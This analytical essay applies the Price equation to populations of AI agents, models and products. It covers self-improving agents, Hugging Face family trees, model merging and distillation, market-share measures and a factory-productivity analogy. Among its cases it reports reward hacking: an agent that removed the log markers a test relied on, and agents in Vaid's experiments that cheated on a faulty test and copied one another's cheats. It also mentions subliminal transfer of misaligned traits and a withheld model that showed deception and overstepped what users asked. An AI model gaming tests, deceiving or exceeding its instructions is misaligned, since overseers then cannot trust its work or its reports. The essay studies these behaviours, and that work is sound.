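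Developers may also want to divide the transmission term among individual edits, as Potter and colleagues did among operators. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which this fails. The study used four methods to edit the prompts and software around a fixed language model in agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Two groups of edits together raised one agent's success rate on coding tasks from 69.9 to 72.6 per cent, but group A alone lowered it to 69.1 per cent and group B alone to 68.0. The operator equation would assign −0.8 percentage points to A and +3.5 to B if A came first, but +4.6 to A and −1.9 to B if B came first. Because the edits helped only in combination, neither group has a separate effect that the equation could recover.

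All sixteen of Wang and colleagues' evolved agents solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved in eight attempts, but no longer solved others that it had. One agent gained 13 banking tasks and lost 10, while its average success rate rose by 5.2 points. An analyst could treat success on each task as a separate trait to see which tasks an agent gained or lost.

### Judging a parent by its descendants

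*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent. A chosen parent edits its own code to produce a child, a benchmark measures the child's coding ability, and an archive keeps the agents discovered so far. Since editing an agent is a programming task, an agent that programs better might also produce better children.

People wrote the procedure that tells those parents what to change. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this procedure editable too, so descendants can inherit a better way of producing descendants. Two agents with the same benchmark score may then produce descendants that perform very differently.

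The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, evaluates an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the system pools the clade's successes and failures and uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent should have the next child. It draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that the results make plausible, then chooses the agent whose clade has the highest draw. Clades with little data have a wider range of plausible rates, so their agents still have a chance of being chosen.

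This rule can produce a negative selection term for the score that the developers want to raise. Suppose agent A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.40, but the system chooses B as the next parent because B's earlier children did well. The new child scores 0.60. Counting only these three agents, the mean rises from 0.45 to 0.50. The selection term is about −0.017, because the weaker agent had the extra descendant, and the transmission term is about +0.067. The negative term is not a sign of bad selection here. Harris's lineage exponent applies similar reasoning to the long run.

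Wang and colleagues tested how well simpler rules choose parents. In each of four groups, they used the same editing process to produce three children from each of four evolved agents. They defined the best parent as the agent whose children improved most on its score. Picking at random would find it 25 per cent of the time. The selection rules of three existing methods found it, on average, 17.5 and 8.8 per cent of the time in the two banking groups, but 59.5 and 55.7 per cent of the time in the two coding groups. The highest-scoring agent was not the best parent in any group.

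In the three-part equation, this question concerns the cross term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, \Delta z)$. The results suggest that the usual rules can raise it on coding tasks and lower it on banking tasks, though the evidence is limited to four groups and three children per parent. The definition also favours weak parents, because they have more room to improve. A developer who wants the best possible child might still prefer a parent at 0.70 that produces a child at 0.72 over a parent at 0.50 that produces a child at 0.60.

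### Selection inside self-directed search

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares selection and inherited learning with a third process, agent-directed evolution, in which a system generates variants of itself, keeps the best one and continues learning from it. In its main numerical example, individuals choose between two actions, and the ideal probability of choosing the first changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 starts at 0.6 and the rest at 0.4.

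In the Darwinian version, neither lineage learns, so the population adapts only as the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other. In the Lamarckian version, the poorly adapted lineage also closes 10 per cent of its remaining gap in each generation and passes on the improvement. In the agent-directed version, that lineage first generates variants that each close a random part of the gap, up to half, and then learns from the best. Eliminating 99 per cent of the initial loss of growth took an average of 145 generations in the Darwinian version, 22 in the Lamarckian version and 6.2 in the agent-directed version with one variant per generation. With ten variants per generation, the agent-directed version took 3.9 generations.

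With the two lineages as units, the Price equation splits the change in average behaviour into selection and transmission. In the Darwinian version, all the change is selection. In the Lamarckian version, learning moves the average by about 0.02 in the first generation and selection moves it by only about 0.00001, so nearly all the change is transmission.

Part of the change in the agent-directed version is selection among variants, although it also looks like transmission at the lineage level. With ten variants, the average variant moves 0.05 towards the target in the first generation and the best one moves 0.091. Learning then adds 0.011, for a total of 0.102. All of this is transmission if lineages are the units, but if variants are the units, the 0.041 gained by picking the best variant instead of an average one is selection. The nested equation can be used to separate the two levels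 if someone has kept the scores of the nine rejected variants.

If the evaluator mistakenly rewards behaviour close to 0.7 instead of 0.6, searching and learning take the lineage to 0.7 just as quickly, and extra variants get it there sooner. The transmission term would carry the average past the right value within a few generations. Selection could bring it back only through the faster growth of the few individuals at 0.6, which, with these numbers, would need roughly 400 generations to become half of the population.

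### What a log would need to contain

The Price equation itself needs only two populations, their members' trait values and a mapping between them, as *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) notes. Software that trains, edits and copies its units needs a more detailed log:

- Every saved checkpoint, prompt or program should have its own identity number, separate from the machine that holds it.
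- For each new unit, the log should name the source of the weights, the hyperparameters, the prompt and the code, since these can differ.
- Scores from immediately before and after each round of training, editing or copying would allow the analyst to choose the counting interval later.
- Rejected candidates should stay in the log, with their scores and the rule that rejected them.
- Some scores should come from a test that plays no part in choosing parents.

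The separate test guards against lucky scores. Suppose two checkpoints both have a true score of 0.70, but a noisy test gives them 0.68 and 0.72, and the program copies the second over the first. On that test, the selection term is +0.02. Retesting the copies gives an average of 0.70, so the transmission term is −0.02. Selection seems to have helped and training to have done harm, although the true score stayed at 0.70 throughout. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using one set of tasks to choose models and another to report results.

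*A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that later changes depend on the full distribution of traits, so the log should keep every unit's score, not just the mean.

With such a log, an analyst can calculate exactly how much copying, training and editing each contributed to a rise, for any stated units and interval. To learn what would have happened without copying, the developer still has to run the system with copying switched off, as Xu and colleagues did.

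The agents also must not be able to alter the log. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the log markers the test relied on. In a Price calculation based on that score, the edit would count as a large improvement in the transmission term, and any copies of the agent would add to the selection term.

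## Models with several parents or none

The classical Price equation requires every model to have exactly one parent, but some models don't, even when the log is complete. Merged and distilled models draw on several sources, and a model trained from random weights has no parent if nothing in the earlier population contributed to it. The analyst can assign such a model one parent anyway, or use a version of the equation with looser rules about parentage.

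### A term for newcomers

Suppose variants A and B keep their flattery rates of 10 and 30 per cent, and the company adds a third model, N, trained from scratch. Flattery appears in 60 per cent of N's answers. A and B each drop from 50 to 40 per cent of the traffic, and N gets the remaining 20 per cent. The overall flattery rate rises from 0.20 to 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.28.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith allow for such newcomers, and Frank gives a simplified version of their idea. If a share $p$ of the later population has no ancestors, and its average trait is $\bar z^*$, then

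$$\Delta\bar z = (1-p)\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + E(w\,\Delta z)\big] + p\,(\bar z^* - \bar z)$$

Fitness is now a unit's contribution to the part of the later population that has ancestors. A and B still split that part evenly, so both have a fitness of 1, and neither has changed. The square bracket is therefore zero, and the entry term is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.08, which is the entire rise.

The entry term does not include all of a newcomer's effects. If N had taken more of its users from A than from B, leaving A with 30 per cent of the traffic and B with 50, the overall rate would have reached 0.30. Entry would still contribute 0.08, but the other 0.02 of the increase would count as selection between A and B, even though N's arrival shifted the balance between them.

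Ecologists who count a population can add arrivals and subtract departures. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* points out that migration is harder to include in the Price equation because the equation depends on who descends from whom.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's own equation treats ancestors and descendants symmetrically and allows any pattern of links between them. Counting links is one way to derive such an equation. Let $C_i$ be the number of links from ancestor $i$, divided by the average per ancestor, and let $D_j$ be the number of links to descendant $j$, divided by the average per descendant. Averaged over links, the ancestors' trait is $\bar z + \mathrm{Cov}(C, z)$ and the descendants' trait is $\bar z' + \mathrm{Cov}(D, z')$. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

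$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(C, z) + E_{\text{links}}(z'_j - z_i) - \mathrm{Cov}(D, z')$$

The last term corrects for counting descendants with two parents twice, which caused trouble with crossover, and for leaving out descendants with no parents. If every descendant has exactly one parent, $D_j$ is always 1, so the last term is zero and the equation reduces to the Price equation.

The two formulas give the same total but can split it differently. When N takes more users from A, the link formula (with each percentage point of traffic as a unit) gives 0.025 for selection and 0.075 for entry, while Frank's version gives 0.02 and 0.08. The results differ because the link formula compares the newcomer with the surviving models, whereas Frank's version compares it with the old average.

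### Giving each link a degree

Counting links treats a model that supplied nine tenths of a merged model's weights the same as one that supplied a tenth. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, instead gives the link between source $i$ and outcome $j$ a degree, $r_{ij}$, from 0 to 1. A child with two equal parents has a link of 0.5 to each. A male honeybee has a link of 1 to his mother, because all his genes come from her.

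Let $q_i$ be a source's share of the earlier population and $s_j$ an outcome's share of the later one. Borgstede scales the links so that they average 1, and defines fitness as a source's average link to the outcomes:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_j q_i s_j r_{ij}}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j s_j\gamma_{ij}$$

The links also give a predicted trait for each outcome, $\sum_i q_i\gamma_{ij}z_i$. If $\delta_j$ is the difference between the actual trait and this prediction, then

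$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + E(\delta_j)$$

The second term is a residual containing whatever the sources do not predict, so it combines changes within lineages with the effects of newcomers.

In the original entry case, the residual is correct at 0.08, but the predictions for individual models are strange. N has no links, so its predicted flattery rate is zero. Scaling the remaining links up to average 1 gives A a predicted rate of 12.5 per cent and B a rate of 37.5 per cent, although neither model changed. These errors cancel in the total. An analyst who wants meaningful residuals for single models should put newcomers in a separate entry term and make every other model's links add up to the same total after weighting by the sources' shares.

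Now suppose that N was not trained from scratch, but that the traffic and the flattery rates are the same as before. The split depends on where N came from:

| N's parentage | Selection | Transmission | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| A | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Half from each | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

The extended equations work with all four rows. They allow calculations with degrees of parentage, but those degrees have to come from evidence about how N was made.

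### Family trees on Hugging Face

When developers publish a model, they often name its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these statements to map family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. One tree begins with an IBM language model and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, only two of which have children of their own. Some other trees are almost 40 generations deep.

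*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models received 21 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, and that models derived in two or more rounds received 7 per cent.

Laufer and colleagues compared related models by their metadata, such as licence, languages and task. Relatives were more alike than random pairs, as expected. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child.

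Random copying errors would instead make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. If each child changed 10 of 100 traits at random, it would differ from its parent in 10 traits and from its sibling in nearly 20. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if many of them change in the same direction. These shared changes do not average out in the Price equation, so the transmission term for such traits can be large.

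Individual traits also tended to change in the same direction. The licence changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, and a single ordering of the 20 most common licences matched the direction of 84 per cent of the changes. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Fine-tuned models also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English.

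These findings are about descriptions of models, and the descriptions may change for reasons unrelated to the weights. The documentation of about 30 per cent of derived models contains a phrase such as "automatically generated", and siblings could look alike only because their developers used the same software. The similarity analysis also leaves out merged models, which were much rarer than other derivatives. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more popular, almost all the models could end up in one connected family.

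A more serious problem for a Price calculation is that the trees include only the links that developers logged. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model as founders of separate families because each appears as its own base model. An analyst who used these records would also count an unlogged fine-tune as a newcomer. If N was an unlogged fine-tune of B, the analyst would attribute 0.08 to entry instead of 0.02 to selection and 0.06 to transmission.

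### Recovering ancestry from weights

Missing links may be recoverable from the models' weights. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, argue that most model documentation does not describe ancestry accurately, but that the weights preserve it. Their method looks for a directed minimal spanning tree, which connects all the models in a collection by the parent-to-child links with the lowest total score. In their experiments, it reconstructed complex family trees.

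A tree gives each model at most one parent, so this method keeps the classical rule. It would have to assign a merged model to only one of its sources. It also can't show a teacher's contribution to a student, because a teacher passes on text or other outputs, and its weights may look nothing like the student's.

Even a small error rate matters when a model has a lot of traffic. If the method mistook B for A as the parent of N, the selection term would change from 0.02 to −0.02. With a 10 per cent chance of that mistake, the expected selection term would be 0.016, but no single reconstruction would give that value. Reporting the split for each plausible tree, along with the tree's probability, would be better.

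### Traits carried by unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning show why neither shared weights nor training data is enough on its own to identify a distilled model's parents. A rule based only on weights would count just the starting checkpoint as a parent, and one based only on data would count just the teacher.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls. The student came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Data that appeared harmless could also pass on misaligned behaviour. They reported that the effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

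The teacher's influence therefore depended on the student's starting weights. Replacing either the teacher or the starting model would have removed the effect, so each could be credited with all of it. Two degrees of parentage that add up to 1 cannot represent this dependence. Similarly, the two groups of agent edits that helped only in combination could not be assigned separate effects.

The condition is less strict in the 2026 *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. A summary by the DAIR.AI Academy, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, reports that this version includes transfer between networks with different starting weights on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. According to Nature Asia, the mechanism is still unclear, and the traits studied were simple, such as favourite animals and trees.

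Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how complex its changes can be. In the open models that showed the effect, it was generally strongest at intermediate ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

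The system prompt could also determine whether the inherited trait appeared. In one test, a Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When asked about its favourite animal under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers. Under Qwen's usual system prompt, it did so in 0.9 per cent. An analyst could therefore find almost complete inheritance or almost none in the same student, depending on the system prompt.

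Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile and results from the training settings. This is well supported for the open models they tested, but less certain for the OpenAI models in the original experiments, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A student may also inherit something other than the trait the analyst is tracking. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to show traits related to the teacher's. These related traits formed clusters that appeared across the models tested. If an analyst tracks only the teacher's favourite colour, for example, a student's shift towards a related colour will look like a failure of inheritance.

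### Weights, data or influence

The best way to measure degree of parentage depends on the question. Shared weights suit a licence dispute, which may depend on whether someone built on another developer's model. Shared data suit a search for every model that learned from a faulty teacher. For explaining a change in how much models flatter users, the best measure is each source's influence on that behaviour.

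For a merged model, the proportions in which the developer mixed the parents' weights are only a first guess at each parent's share, because a network's behaviour does not generally change in proportion to its weights. If the mix is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, the merged model's rate of flattery need not lie 30 per cent of the way from A's rate to B's.

If an analyst works backwards from the result and chooses degrees of parentage that make the transmission term zero, that zero is as uninformative as the one for flattering and plain answers. Suppose a student starts with a flattery rate of 10 per cent, learns from a teacher with a rate of 50 per cent, and ends at 40 per cent. Assigning 75 per cent of the parentage to the teacher and 25 per cent to the starting checkpoint predicts the result exactly, so the transmission term is zero.

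Intervening on the sources avoids the circularity. If a teacher with a rate of 30 per cent instead of 50 would have left the student at 30 instead of 40, each point of flattery in the teacher adds half a point to the student. If a starting checkpoint at 20 per cent instead of 10 would have left the student at 42, each point in the checkpoint adds a fifth of a point. Scaling these effects to add up to 1 gives the teacher about 71 per cent of the parentage and the checkpoint about 29. The predicted rate is then 38.6 per cent, and the remaining 1.4 points are change during training.

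These degrees apply only to flattery, within the range of rates tested and with the same training method. Hintze's distilled student, which inherited one trait much better than another, would need a different degree for each. This is a serious drawback for an analyst who wants one family tree for every purpose, but a single tree could be misleading when the aim is to explain a particular change.

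### Behaviour copied between running agents

Influence can also pass between models whose weights never change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. Every correct solution failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents could be honest by submitting code that failed or reporting the problem, or they could cheat by making their code pass anyway.

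In one experiment, agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which were marked as accepted if they passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

Nothing evolved if the units are the models' weights, but if the units are submissions, a submission in the record that cheats is a plausible parent of later ones that cheat. Matching the text of submissions could miss this descent, because in the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated wrote original code. The agents picked up a method from one another, or a sense that the method was allowed.

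Some cheats had no parent in the record. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of the agents cheated. Vaid traced much of this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. In a Price calculation over submissions, these first cheats belong in the entry term, or in the transmission term if the analyst counts the instructions as a unit.

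Some agents that cheated after seeing a cheat would have cheated anyway, so seeing one first does not prove descent. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 44 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats and 96 per cent when it contained one. If seeing a cheat never prevented one, it accounts for (96 − 44)/96, or about 54 per cent, of the later cheats. For the older gpt-4.1, the rates were 9 and 86 per cent, which gives about 90 per cent. These fractions are a reasonable measure of parentage because they come from changing what the agents saw.

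Parentage does not divide neatly among several parents. Three accepted cheats in the record raised the rate for gpt-5.6-luna to 100 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for one. Assigning each cheat a third of the parentage would be a convention, since any one of them alone would have had almost the same effect.

In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. If parents are defined by causal influence, the cheating submissions descend partly from the honest ones, and their difference from their parents counts as transmission. A mapping based on resemblance would exclude the honest submissions as parents.

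In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the previous submissions of six neighbours, and one agent in each network was set to cheat in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents gave no warnings, the share of submissions that were cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. If each submission descends from the previous one at the same position in the network, every fitness is 1 and the whole rise of 0.19 is transmission, but if cheats descend only from cheats and honest submissions only from honest ones, the whole rise is selection. If nine tenths of the final cheats descend from earlier cheats and the other tenth from honest submissions, while all honest submissions have honest parents, selection is 0.27 − 0.11 = 0.16 and transmission is 0.03.

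In Vaid's network data, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others, so some copying is likely. But the nine tenths is an invented figure, and these percentages alone are not enough to calculate the real one, because neighbours may have influenced one another over several rounds and an agent's cheating could have more than one source.

Rejected submissions could still have descendants. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. The fitness of a submission in a shared record depends on who can read it as well as on whether it passes. In population-based training, by contrast, a checkpoint can no longer be copied once the program overwrites it.

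Inheritance also depended on what the next agent received. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Among agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39 and 32 per cent. Some models did not copy cheats at all. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

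### Records that would fix the mapping

To establish parentage for merged, distilled and interacting models, developers would need to record more than the name of a base model:

- For a merged model, the record should list every source and the proportion or rule used to combine its weights.
- For a distilled model, it should identify the starting checkpoint, the teacher, the prompts under which the teacher wrote the data, and any filtering. The fine-tuning method and the student's system prompt belong there too.
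- For a model trained from scratch, "no parent" should be an explicit entry, so that nobody confuses it with a missing one. The record should still name any models whose outputs were in the training data.
- For agents, the record should show which submissions, labels and messages each agent had read before it acted. A list of who belonged to the team is not enough, because an agent may never open a teammate's work.

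These records identify the possible parents, but only comparisons in which one source changes can measure their influence. A developer could train the same student on data from a second teacher, or hide a teammate's submission from half of the agents. If analysts fixed the rule for calculating degrees before looking at the results, they would not be able to choose the parentage that gives the split they prefer. Borgstede warns that influence between people will often be difficult to measure in practice. Developers have the advantage that they can start a second copy of an agent from the same state and show it a different record.

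## Deployed products and how their success is counted

Most users choose a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, rather than a checkpoint, and their subscriptions and traffic go to that product whichever weights generate the answers. This is the main argument for treating products as units. If a chatbot loses customers because it is slow, expensive or hard to use, customers are selecting among whole products, each with its own model, interface and price. Measuring a product's success for the Price equation requires only its market share at two dates, so a growing product does not have to reproduce in the biological sense.

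### When the name and the weights come apart

MacRumors (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's Chat tab for four paid tiers. ChatGPT kept its name and subscribers while the model's weights changed.

Suppose two chatbots, P and Q, each have half of the market. P flatters the user in 30 per cent of its answers and Q in 10 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. P's maker then swaps in a new model that flatters in 40 per cent of its answers, and no customers switch. The average rises to 25 per cent.

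| Units | Selection | Transmission | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Models, if the new one has no parent | −0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Models, if the new one descends from P's old one | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

If products are the units, P became more flattering. If models are the units and the new model was trained from scratch, P's maker withdrew the more flattering of the two old models, which counts as selection against flattery, and then introduced a model that flatters even more. An engineer looking for the source of the flattery needs to know which of the last two rows is true.

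One name can also cover two sets of weights at the same time. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, ranked a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's later statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". The leaderboard then added the version that Meta had released for download. Anyone who combined the first version's score with the second version's downloads would have paired the trait of one model with the fitness of another.

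Several products can also share one model. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI also uses one model in several products. Its always-on agents, called "dots", run on GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI (2026).

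Fable 5 redirects certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. So most of Fable's traffic belongs to the model it shares with Mythos, and the rest belongs to Opus.

Suppose Fable passes every cybersecurity request it receives to a weaker model, while Mythos answers all of its own. If Mythos's share of these requests rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the proportion answered by the stronger model rises by the same amount. If the two products are the units, the whole rise of 0.10 is selection. An analyst who treated everything built on the shared model as one unit would record the rise as transmission, even though the weights did not change.

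The safest small unit is a combination of product and weights, such as "Fable, answered by Opus 4.8". The analyst can group these combinations by product or by weights, depending on the question, and use the nested Price equation either way. This requires the company to record which model produced each answer, since customers usually cannot tell.

### Users, tokens, revenue and compute

The analyst must also decide what counts as success. Downloads can be counted only for open-weight models, and a downloaded model may serve a million people or nobody. Counting users gives equal weight to someone who asks one question a month and someone who runs an agent all day, whereas counting tokens gives more weight to the person running the agent. Revenue leaves out free users and changes with the price. Compute, which Harris uses, makes a product look more successful if it needs more computation to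 do the same work.

These measures can disagree about which product is winning. In an invented example, A is a coding agent that flatters in 10 per cent of its answers, and B is a free chatbot that flatters in 30 per cent. Neither changes, so all the change in average flattery is selection. B attracts many new users, while A's existing customers give it longer tasks:

| Measure of success | A's share before | A's share after | Average flattery before | Average flattery after | Selection |
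|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20% | 10% | 0.26 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| Tokens | 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Revenue | 60% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Compute | 40% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

All four rows are correct. The first gives the rate for the product an average user has, and the second gives the rate for the product that generated an average token. Someone worried about how flattery affects people should probably use the first.

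Open and closed models on Chatbot Arena can be compared on one scale, the number of "battles" in which each model's answers appear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that closed models received 61.4 per cent of the data from these battles, 83 open-weight models received 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent. The open-weight group has about twice as many models as the open-source group but received more than three times as much of the data.

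LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed the share for open models in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, giving 40.9 per cent rather than 8.8 per cent. Most of the difference comes from which models are called open. The 8.8 per cent covers only fully open-source models, and Singh and colleagues' two open groups add up to 38.6 per cent.

A model's share of battles is also an odd measure of success, because the operator, LMArena, decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that the most-shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, compared with 3.3 per cent for models from Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Singh and colleagues also counted 205 public models, out of 243, that LMArena had cut to almost no battles without announcing it. If fitness is measured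 by share of battles, those models have a fitness near zero, however popular they are elsewhere.

### What economists found in factories

Economists face a similar choice of measures when they study productivity. An industry's productivity can rise because its factories improve, because production shifts to the better ones, or because new factories replace old ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, used census data on US manufacturing plants to test how much the measured contribution of each source depends on the formula.

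Let $s$ be a plant's share of its industry and $p$ its productivity, so that the industry's productivity is $P = \sum s\,p$. A prime marks the later date. Their preferred formula has five terms:

$$\Delta P = \underbrace{\sum_{C} s\,\Delta p}_{\text{within}} + \underbrace{\sum_{C} (p-P)\,\Delta s}_{\text{between}} + \underbrace{\sum_{C} \Delta p\,\Delta s}_{\text{cross}} + \underbrace{\sum_{N} s'(p'-P)}_{\text{entry}} - \underbrace{\sum_{X} s\,(p-P)}_{\text{exit}}$$

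$C$ stands for plants that continue, $N$ for new plants and $X$ for plants that close. The within term is the improvement there would have been if every continuing plant had kept its original share. The between term is positive if plants that started above the industry's average gained share. The cross term is positive if the plants that improved most also gained share. A new plant adds to growth if its productivity is above the industry's original average, and a closure adds to growth if the plant's productivity was below that average.

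This decomposition is the Price equation with an entry term added and the selection and transmission terms each split in two. A plant that closes has a fitness of zero, so the selection term is the sum of the between and exit terms. The transmission term is the sum of the within and cross terms.

The second formula replaces each plant's original share with the average of its shares at the two dates, and does the same for productivity. This removes the cross term by splitting it equally between the within and between terms. The formula also compares every plant's productivity with the average of the industry's old and new productivity.

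The table shows the two formulas' results for 1977 to 1987, as percentages of total growth. Multifactor productivity compares output with labour, capital and materials combined. Net entry combines entry and exit.

| Productivity measure | Shares based on | Formula | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor | Output | First | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| Multifactor | Output | Second | 65 | 10 | – | 25 |
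| Output per hour | Output | First | 45 | −13 | 37 | 31 |
| Output per hour | Output | Second | 64 | 6 | – | 31 |
| Output per hour | Hours worked | First | 77 | 8 | −14 | 29 |
| Output per hour | Hours worked | Second | 70 | 0 | – | 30 |

The two rows for output per hour under the first formula use the same plants, trait and dates but different measures of plant size, which changes the sign of both the between and cross terms. Shifts between continuing plants reduced productivity growth by about 3.3 points out of 25.6 when size is measured by output, but added about 1.7 points out of 21.3 when it is measured by hours.

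The cross term changes sign because plants that raised their output per hour tended to produce more while using less labour. In steel, for example, the workforce at the average steelworker's mill fell from 7,000 to 4,000 between 1980 and 1985, and large productivity gains followed. Such a mill shrinks when measured by hours worked, even if it keeps its share of output. Similarly, if a new version of a chatbot answers in half as many tokens, its share of tokens may fall while its users become happier with it.

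Foster and colleagues' figures also give a rough estimate of the full selection term when hours are the measure. Plants that closed had 25 per cent of the hours in 1977 and were about 17 per cent less productive than those that continued. Their closure therefore added about 3.2 points to growth. Adding the 1.7 points from shifts between continuing plants gives about 4.9 points, or 23 per cent of the total. An analyst who followed only the surviving plants would miss most of this selection.

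Foster and colleagues found neither formula best for every purpose. The first separates the processes more cleanly but is sensitive to errors in the data. If a plant reports too many hours in one year, it will look both larger and less productive that year, which creates a spurious negative cross term. The second formula reduces this problem by averaging, but its within term includes some of the effect of plants changing size. Measurement error and real changes, such as those in steel, could each explain part of the difference between the formulas' results.

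They were more confident about net entry, which contributed between 25 and 31 per cent in every row. They concluded that replacing weak plants with better ones mattered, but that the contribution of shifts between continuing plants depended heavily on the method. An analyst of AI products could likewise report results from several formulas and trust the components for which the results are similar.

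Percentages can mislead when the total change is small. Between 1977 and 1982, multifactor productivity grew by only 2.7 points. The first formula attributes −9 per cent of this growth to improvement within plants, and the second attributes 49 per cent. In points, these are about −0.2 and 1.3, a difference that looks less dramatic.

The share of change that comes from entry and exit also depends on the length of the interval. In the studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, plants that had opened within the past year accounted for about 1 per cent of US manufacturing employment, while those that had opened within the past ten years accounted for 26 per cent. Companies replace AI models much faster than they replace factories, so even over a year or two, an analyst who uses models as units may find that almost all the change is entry and exit, while one who uses products finds mostly transmission.

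### Candidates that never reach the market

Some of the strongest selection happens before customers see a product. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in October.

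GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, so its fitness is zero if the population is candidates for release and undefined if the population is products. Suppose a company has three candidates that deceive testers in 2, 4 and 12 per cent of trials, and releases the first two equally widely. The average deception rate falls from 6 to 3 per cent, which is a selection term of −0.03. A list of released models includes only the first two, so it omits the decision to withhold the third, which produced the whole drop.

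A withheld model may still have descendants if its developer reuses its base model. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would use Astra's base model for further research. The base model could therefore have high fitness as a set of weights, even though Astra failed as a product.

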